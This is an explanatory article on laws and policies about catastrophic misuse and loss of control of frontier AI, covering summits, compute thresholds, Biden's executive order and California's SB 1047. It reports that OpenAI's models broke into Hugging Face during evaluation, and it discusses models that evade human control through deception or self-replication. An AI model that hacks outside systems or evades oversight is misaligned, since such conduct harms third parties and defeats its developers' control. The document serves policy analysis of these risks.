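# Laws and policies on catastrophic misuse and loss of control of frontier AI

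## What these laws target and the tools they use

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. These models can write software, explain laboratory methods and, as "agents", operate a computer with little supervision. Governments began writing rules for them in 2023, the year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. California adopted a law known as SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The US federal government has acted mostly through executive orders, export controls and agreements with companies, while members of Congress have proposed bills that would go further.

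Frontier AI laws target rare events on a very large scale, while most AI law concerns other issues, such as privacy, discrimination and copyright. The three states define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. Lawmakers have in mind both catastrophic misuse, in which people use a model to cause mass harm, and loss of control, in which a model acts outside the control of its developer or user. The European Union uses a broader term, systemic risk, which also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation.

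### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a model does what its user asks and the user's purpose is dangerous. For example, a chatbot might give a person with no laboratory training the steps for growing a dangerous virus and correct their mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help such novices. The report adds that it is hard to assess how much the physical difficulty of the work still holds novices back.

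In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, while OpenAI was evaluating them, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. This is an example of loss of control rather than misuse, because the break-in came from the models' conduct and not from a criminal customer.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly than everyday speech does, as scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. The Hugging Face breach doesn't meet this definition because people stopped it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body established by the UN General Assembly, uses a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in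 2026* (2026), which announces its brief on the breach. The panel considers control lost when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Legislators have used their own wording, which determines whether an incident counts in law.

Experts disagree about how likely the severe scenarios are. Bengio and colleagues say these scenarios require a model with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the ability. By September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that review and also co-chairs the UN panel, held that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment were all present in the Hugging Face case. The panel itself did not predict a severe loss of control. A month later *Assessing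 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated such scenarios as only weakly plausible, but recommended that governments keep monitoring the component abilities that would make them possible. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that a model can do damage its developer did not intend, but much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop one.

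Misuse and loss of control require different precautions. To prevent misuse, a developer can screen customers, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious use. Those measures do little when the model itself causes the trouble and only the developer's own testers are using it. Limits on what the model can reach and do are more important in that case. Bengio and colleagues point to how critical the surrounding systems are, which resources and channels the model can access, and which actions it has permission to take.

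The line between misuse and loss of control is not always clear, because a person could deliberately instruct a model to escape oversight. The state laws show the same overlap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the routes to catastrophe that California's law covers. They include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is misuse, and a model evading the control of its developer or user, which is loss of control. Another route is a crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention. This could be either, since a criminal might have given the model the task or the model might have started it without being asked.

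American legislators addressed loss of control later than misuse. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* and traces the category of loss of control to SB 53 in 2025, after which Illinois and New York took it up. Earlier bills already covered weapons and cyberattacks.

### The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments

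Catastrophic misuse and loss of control reached the agenda of heads of government in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern, and said developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The signatories promised research, cooperation and policies suited to each country, but the declaration created no legal duty.

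Companies made more specific promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, before the following summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable" and explain how the company would stay below them. If no precaution could keep a model under its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. The commitments cover severe risks in general and do not mention loss of control. The UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that 27 nations had also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks.

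The Seoul promises were voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds and revise its approach later. Compliance has been uneven. CSIS cites an independent tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. But legislators in California, New York and Illinois have since made the central promise, publishing a safety framework, a legal requirement.

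### Training compute

Laws on frontier models need a way to identify which models they cover. Most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. A slow cluster running for a year can reach the same total as a fast one running for a month. A legal cutoff based on this total is called a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act imposes its heavier duties starting at 10^25 operations, while the American state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

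Two numbers give a good estimate of the total. One is the count of the model's parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The other is the count of training tokens, the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model processes during training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. About four more follow when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter so as to reduce the error. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

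C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is well above the European threshold and a little over a third of the threshold in the American state laws. A model of the same size would cross the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and the American one after about 42 trillion.

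Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these the formula should include only the active parameters. Developers also keep training a model after its main run to make it better at reasoning or at particular tasks. California's threshold includes that later training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it afterwards.

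Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. Whether it is a good indicator of danger is disputed. The states also consider company size, placing heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Five legal tools

The American and European measures have five recurring tools for regulating the companies they cover: disclosure, a duty to take care, liability for harm, approval before release, and emergency orders. These tools differ in how much they let the company decide and in whether they take effect before or after something goes wrong.

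Disclosure rules leave companies the most discretion, because no official has to agree that their precautions are good enough. A company must publish its safety framework and, in California, a report on each new frontier model before deploying it. It must also report any critical safety incident to the authorities within a fixed time. These rules are meant to push companies towards better practice through publicity and the risk of a penalty for failing to publish or report. Their obvious weakness is that companies describe their own conduct. Independent audits, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its framework or the law, are meant to correct for this. CSIS found that Illinois made outside scrutiny compulsory, while California and New York left it to the companies. Bengio, who helped to draft the EU's code of practice, argued that companies should not "grade their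 own homework".

A duty of care covers what a company does as well as what it publishes. Developers must take precautions that are reasonable given the danger, and they can breach the duty before anyone is hurt. For example, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited companies from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This kind of standard can keep up with the technology because what counts as reasonable changes as knowledge improves, but it is also vague, and a developer may learn only from a court that its precautions fell short. The European Union has tried to reduce that uncertainty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, in broad terms, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a separate code of practice describes measures that would satisfy the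 requirement.

Liability applies after harm occurs, when an injured person, or sometimes the state, sues the developer for compensation. Under a fault-based rule, the claimant must show that the developer was careless, while under strict liability it can be enough to show that the developer's model caused the harm. Causation is likely to be hard to prove when a criminal, a customer and a model all contributed. The 2025 version of RAISE addressed this by requiring that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, that those activities be a "substantial factor" in it, and that reasonable precautions could have prevented it. The prospect of paying compensation can make a developer more careful in advance, but this incentive weakens for the largest disasters because no developer can pay more than it owns.

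Companies can normally launch a product unless a rule forbids it, but under pre-release approval a developer must submit its model to an official body and wait for permission, much as a drug maker does. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The idea returned in 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. According to CSIS, the White House considered a mandatory review, then in June chose a voluntary arrangement under which companies can give officials early access. Unlike approval, early access does not give officials the power to refuse a model. Even a licence check can come too late to prevent some incidents, because it happens only at release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were under evaluation inside OpenAI.

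Governments use emergency orders when a danger has already come to light. An official directs a company to withdraw a model, restrict who may use it or halt some activity, and the company has to comply at short notice. The order can come before or after anyone suffers harm. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models. Emergency orders are fast, but they give officials wide discretion and the company and its customers little warning. They also depend on officials knowing about the danger, which is one reason to require incident reports, and on the company being able to comply. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to build in a way to carry out a full shutdown. This was among the bill's most controversial provisions, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state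 bills.

### Open weights and preemption

A shutdown order works on a model that runs on its developer's computers, but anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them on private machines and alter them. Bengio and colleagues credit open-weight models with large benefits for research and for users with few resources. However, a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring.

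Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Through this power, called preemption, Congress could replace state rules for frontier models with a single national standard or simply remove them.

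## President Biden's 2023 executive order and its reporting rule

Executive Order 14110 was the first US measure to name both catastrophic misuse and loss of control. President Joe Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Most of it concerned other subjects, including civil rights, the immigration of AI researchers and copyright. Section 4 required developers of the most capable models to tell the government what they were training, how they were protecting it and the results of their safety tests. Developers did not need permission to train or release a model.

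An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only if a statute gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, and part of the later dispute was about whether that law authorized the duties in his order.

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The reporting duty applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is one that people can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the first part of the definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the model must be trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, which means learning from raw data (for example by predicting the next word) rather than from human labels. It must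 also have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts, which excludes a program that only forecasts the weather.

The rest of the definition concerns ability. The model must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of how a model might do so:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
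- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target;
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

These were only examples, so other serious risks could also count. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to gain such abilities. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model, so a chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent was covered even if it refused every request to do so.

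The wording on human control covers only evasion through deception or obfuscation. A model that hides its plans from a monitoring system easily fits this description, while a model that breaks out of a test environment through a software flaw fits better under the part on cyberattacks. The wording also doesn't specify who is evading control, so it could describe a person using a model to hide from the authorities as well as a model acting on its own. The definition covers what a model is able to do, and the order did not require a company to tell the government when a model had actually escaped the company's control.

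### The thresholds and where they came from

The order set numerical thresholds for which models and computing clusters companies had to report, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The department proposed some changes in September 2024.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
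| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | A separate survey, also at 10^23 |
| Computing clusters | One datacenter, links above 100 gigabits per second, capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Any number of sites, links above 300 gigabits per second, capacity above 10^20 operations per second |

Only the order's threshold for clusters measures speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* incorrectly described 10^26, a total number of operations, as a number of calculations per second. A cluster at the order's threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) equated 10^26 operations with a training run costing about $100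 million.

In April 2023, six months before the order, Jason Matheny testified to a Senate subcommittee and proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Matheny is the president of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. He suggested a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs. A bit operation is a smaller unit than the arithmetic operations in the order, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

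Jeff Alstott, also of RAND, discussed the 10^26 threshold in the Senate on September 19, 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. He described it as several times larger than for any AI system yet made. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed that developers above the threshold be required not only to report but also to protect their models from theft and undergo independent assessments, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. The government could also hold back a model that was not safe enough. Biden's order used the same threshold but did not give the government that power.

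RAND's influence became a political issue. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), the committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz, cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, but it did not include the recommended power to stop a release.

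The order does not explain why the threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. One likely reason is that models of DNA and proteins are usually far smaller than chatbots, so a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered them.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes the case for a compute threshold and also uses 10^26 operations as its example. Such a threshold is simple and objective, and a company that can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply. The paper acknowledges that better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, so new models below a fixed threshold become more dangerous over time. It suggests lowering the threshold by formula as models improve. Another problem is that someone could further train an open-weight model that was below the threshold until its total compute exceeded the limit.

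### What companies had to report

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Developers had to describe any training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave) and any steps they had taken in response.

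The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or use tools to influence real or virtual events, and on the possibility of "self-replication or propagation". Self-replication matters for loss of control because a model that can copy itself to other machines is harder to shut down. The order did not require companies to run any of these tests.

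Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The order also called for rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Those rules were based on emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). A company would notify BIS every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions about the topics in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would still have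 to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the rule would take respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total. The rule defined training broadly enough to include later fine-tuning, but it applied the threshold to a "training run". A company that did a modest amount of further training on someone else's open-weight model could therefore argue that it had nothing to report, even if the combined training exceeded 10^26 operations.

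### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president prepare American industry to supply the country's defense. BIS relied on the act's power to demand information for studies of whether industry can do so. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know who was building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for settings where an accident could kill, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. BIS also said it needed to know about the models' dangerous abilities so that the defense industry could prepare for adversaries who used them.

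Critics objected that this use of the Act stretched a statute about production into one about product safety. Even the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that wanted more reporting of dangerous capabilities, acknowledged in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* that the courts could strike down that use of the Act. Cruz made a broader political complaint, accusing the administration of restricting AI "through regulatory fiat" and of using safety as a pretext for controlling speech.

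The government had a reasonable case for asking who was building these models and how well they were protected, because the Act expressly allows studies of industrial capability and its definition of national defense includes homeland security. Its case for demanding the results of self-replication tests every quarter, with no end date, was weaker, because this looks more like supervising a product than surveying an industry. No court ruled on the question before the order ended.

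The thresholds limited the reporting duty to 15 companies at most, so Cruz described it too broadly when he wrote that it let officials monitor every company developing, or even considering, an AI model. The order required companies to report their test results but not to achieve any particular score, and BIS promised to keep the answers confidential.

### Was the threshold arbitrary?

The threshold drew criticism from investors and researchers. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research nonprofit, argued in a July 2024 paper that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such thresholds as a proxy for risk. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the computing thresholds in BIS's rule in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*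 (Omaar, 2024).

The order would have required a company training a model to cure cancer only to fill in a questionnaire, so Horowitz's question is a weaker objection to it than to a ban or a licence. Hooker's argument is harder to answer. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at Hugging Face, told ABC News that the measure was made in good faith but was already becoming obsolete, because developers were doing more with smaller models. The government answered that the number was temporary. The order told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, and BIS said it would do so as technology advanced. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, conceded that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing.

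### Open-weight models

The order made no exception for open-weight models, though requiring a company to explain how it guards its weights makes little sense if it plans to publish them. Horowitz complained more generally that regulators assumed only a handful of big companies would build the best models and that those companies could meet any requirement. In response to concerns about small firms, BIS said that its threshold was above all or virtually all models in use, and that only companies with vast computing power could reach it.

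The order separately directed another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), to consider whether to go further and restrict the release of weights. The NTIA received 332 public comments, and some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as it protects some software. The agency published its answer in July 2024.

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what already exists. It counted only risks from future models that were greater than the risks from comparable closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation, because no policy can recall those weights. It applied the same test to benefits.

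On this basis, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It reported that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks uncertain, partly because attackers already had free tools. It said the benefits of open weights included safety research by people outside the large companies, better cyber defense and more competition. NTIA recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being, collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and act if the risks grew.

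The marginal-risk test keeps regulators from blaming open models for dangers that would exist without them. But each release raises the baseline for judging the next, so a series of releases could greatly increase risk without any one of them failing the test. NTIA itself cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. It also recognized that proof of danger might come only after a model was public, so it proposed testing leading closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to match them within months or years. However, it said the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of these risks.

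The NTIA report had two notable gaps. The order's definition excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which left out many capable open models, and tools for designing biological molecules were only beginning to exceed that size. The report's chapter on public safety examined weapons and cyberattacks but not models evading human control, although the order's definition named all three.

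### The revocation and what survived

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Another order required the president's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024 (AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and the Commerce Department never finalized it.

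Biden's order used 10^26 only as a placeholder for officials to revise, but the number remained in use after the order ended. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described it as a standard for deciding which models deserve additional scrutiny. California, New York and Illinois all wrote it into law.

The government's testing body also survived. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST soon after Biden signed the order, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both companies continued to work with it. Officials could still test models under these voluntary agreements, but no federal rule now required developers to report the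 results of their own tests.

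## California's SB 1047: the 2024 bill that was vetoed

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It went much further than Biden's executive order, which only required developers to report to the government. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, outlined the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Opposition from technology companies, investors and members of Congress grew over the summer, and Wiener narrowed the bill in August. The Assembly approved the final text on August 28, and the Senate approved it 29 to 9 the next day (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

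### Which models the bill covered

In its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a "covered model" to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. The developer was to estimate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

Biden's order used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but had no cost condition. The difference would have grown over time, because computing gets cheaper. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the bill would no longer have covered a model trained with that many. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operations threshold every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

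A company could also become the developer of a covered model by fine-tuning someone else's covered model, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. At the rough price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost $30 million, so in 2024 the operations test was harder to meet than the cost test.

The original developer's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies of the model, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without fine-tuning. Some fine-tuned copies also counted, and how to treat them became one of the main disputes over the bill.

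### The definition of critical harm

The bill called the disasters it aimed to prevent "critical harms". Four kinds qualified:

- someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
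- a model acting with limited human oversight and causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". The part on limited oversight covered many loss-of-control scenarios without using the term "loss of control". It would have been awkward to apply, because crimes of intent or recklessness depend on a person's state of mind and the bill did not explain how a court should look for the equivalent in software.

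The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, gave an example in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The bill would still cover a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a plan for a biological weapon, even though each paper was public. The developer's model also had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. This resembles the marginal-risk test that the NTIA applied to open weights the same summer, since both depend on what the model added to the means people already had.

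### What developers had to do

The first duties applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down fully and promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, including harms that might follow if someone modified the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish it, leaving out only trade secrets, confidential information and details that would endanger the public.

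The developer had more duties before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat its tests. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer made this judgment itself, without needing an official's approval, and might have to defend it in court.

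In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. The comparison would have rewarded companies for keeping up with the best industry practice. It would have helped less if all of them had weak protocols, although the bill said that none of these factors was conclusive.

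Starting in 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would also have had 72 hours to tell the state attorney general about any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Such incidents included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, the theft or "escape" of its weights, and a critical failure of the controls on it. A developer might therefore have had to report a loss of control before anybody was hurt.

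The bill would also have required any company running a large computing cluster to take precautions when a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The company would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, ask whether it planned to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers to the attorney general or the labor commissioner.

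Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was at most 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and at most 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those caps are $10 million and $30 million, which is small next to a $500 million disaster. But the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, with no cap. Courts could order a company to stop a violation, and developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers.

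### What the August amendments removed

Wiener's August 15 amendments followed many of the suggestions in a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to the Assembly on July 23. Anthropic said it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all its changes. It mainly objected to penalizing companies before any harm had occurred, arguing that AI safety was too new for officials to know which precautions worked. It wanted each company to choose its own precautions, publish them honestly, and share liability if weaknesses in them contributed to a catastrophe.

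| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final text did |
|---|---|
| Penalties before harm only for dishonesty, for failing to have or follow a protocol, or for imminent catastrophic risk | Limited developers' penalties for safety violations to actual harm or an imminent threat, but kept court orders available earlier |
| Protocol quality as a factor in judging reasonable care | Included it |
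| No Frontier Model Division, a proposed new state agency | Removed it, but gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board |
| No rules requiring uniform prices for computing and AI models | Removed them |
| No mention of perjury | Removed it |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Kept them |
| 15 days to report an incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
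| No catch-all category of critical harm | Kept it |

Other critics had asked for some of the same changes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 that executives could face criminal charges for misjudging a risk, because the bill would require them to certify their assessments under penalty of perjury. It also complained that nobody could tell what the bill meant by "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amendments replaced that phrase with "reasonable care". According to Calvin, the sponsors also dropped explicit references to courts ordering a model shut down or deleted, and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning to protect open-source developers.

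On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It estimated that serious misuse of AI could be as little as one to three years away and thought the cost of compliance was manageable. It still worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to decide what reasonable care meant.

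The amendments made the bill rely more on companies' fear of liability for a disaster. This suits a field where best practice changes quickly, but liability is a weaker incentive to prevent the largest disasters. The final bill could still help prevent disasters because it banned unreasonably risky releases and allowed for court orders.

### Shutting down downloaded copies

If the bill had required developers to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, it would have effectively banned publishing the weights of covered models. In an opinion article for *Fortune*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) warned that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on software that might be deleted, and that students would lose access to the models they study.

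Wiener denied that the requirement went so far. In an August 11 reply to Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman who had made a similar criticism, he wrote that developers had to be able to shut down only models in their possession (Wiener, 2024, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*). Andreessen Horowitz had already disputed this reading, arguing that the July text exempted derivatives outside the developer's control from the shutdown rule but did not exempt original models outside its control.

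The final text resolved this in the open-source developers' favor. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered model "controlled by a developer", along with any derivatives that a developer controlled. Li and Andreessen Horowitz both wrote before this version existed. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists versions dated July 3, August 19 and August 22, so a critic writing in early August was working from the July 3 text.

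Andreessen Horowitz also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit as easily as governments. The comparison would have been apt for a switch hidden inside every downloaded copy of a model, but it is weaker when a company only has to be able to turn off models on its own servers. The amendments did not resolve another of the firm's concerns, that a startup relying on a model running on a developer's servers could lose its product overnight if the developer shut the model down. The bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but not how it would affect ordinary customers.

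Because the shutdown rule exempted downloaded copies, it also offered no protection against a dangerous open-weight model. Developers would have had to address that danger before release, and this requirement could have restricted open weights. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange, Yoshua Bengio (2024) acknowledged this, writing that a developer of open models much more advanced than those of 2024 would have to do more than forbid illegal uses in its terms of service.

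### Liability for other people's modifications

Li's other main complaint was that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused it, even though no developer, least of all a beginner, could predict every use. According to GovTech, Meta, whose Llama models are open-weight, likewise called the obligations on developers "disproportionate" because developers could have to answer for how others used their technology. An open-source letter on the website of Mozilla (2024) asked legislators to divide responsibility according to what developers and deployers could each do to prevent harm.

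Under the final text of the bill, a programmer or student who downloaded a covered model and fine-tuned it for less than $10 million was not a developer and had no safety duties. This definition does not support Andreessen Horowitz's claim in August that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law.

The critics had a better case about the company that built the model, which had to take reasonable care that copies and derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk, even after other people had altered them. But the company was liable for someone else's misuse only if the model had caused or materially enabled a disaster and the company had failed to take reasonable care. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not be responsible, because its model had made no difference.

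Anthropic defended shared responsibility in its July letter by contrasting AI models with laptops. It argued that a court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on its machine, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI model can in principle be trained to refuse, so the company that trains it should investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. The argument is persuasive for a model on the company's own servers but harder to apply to an open-weight model, since users can train the refusals away. The developer's main precautions are then to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed and to decide whether to release it at all.

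A drafting flaw made the developer's responsibility least clear for cheap modifications, the kind that worried both sides most. The definition of a derivative covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars to remove its safeguards was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. A court might still have held the original developer responsible, because the safety protocol had to deal with later modifications and the original model could itself have "materially enabled" the harm. The bill defined those modifications to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

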